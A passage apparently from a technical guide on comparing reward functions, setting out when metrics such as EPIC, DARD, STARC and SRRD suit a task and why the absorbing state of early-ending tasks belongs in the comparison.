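| Compare rewards from a small recording | SRRD | Records of most steps between states and their actual successors |
| Predict an agent that makes mistakes | Difference between the Boltzmann or soft-optimal policies | The temperature and the scale of the reward |

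EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD are unsuitable when the scale of the reward matters, because they all remove it. They assign a distance of zero between a reward and the same reward tripled, even though a soft-optimal agent, or a language model trained with a penalty for moving away from its reference model, behaves differently under the two.

When a task can end early, the comparison should include the absorbing state, with its reward kept at zero. EPIC cancels constant shifts, so if that state is left out, adding 2 to the reward at every step before the end doesn't change the distance, even though it changed the best policy in the maze. With the state included, the added 2 no longer applies to every step, so the distance can detect it.
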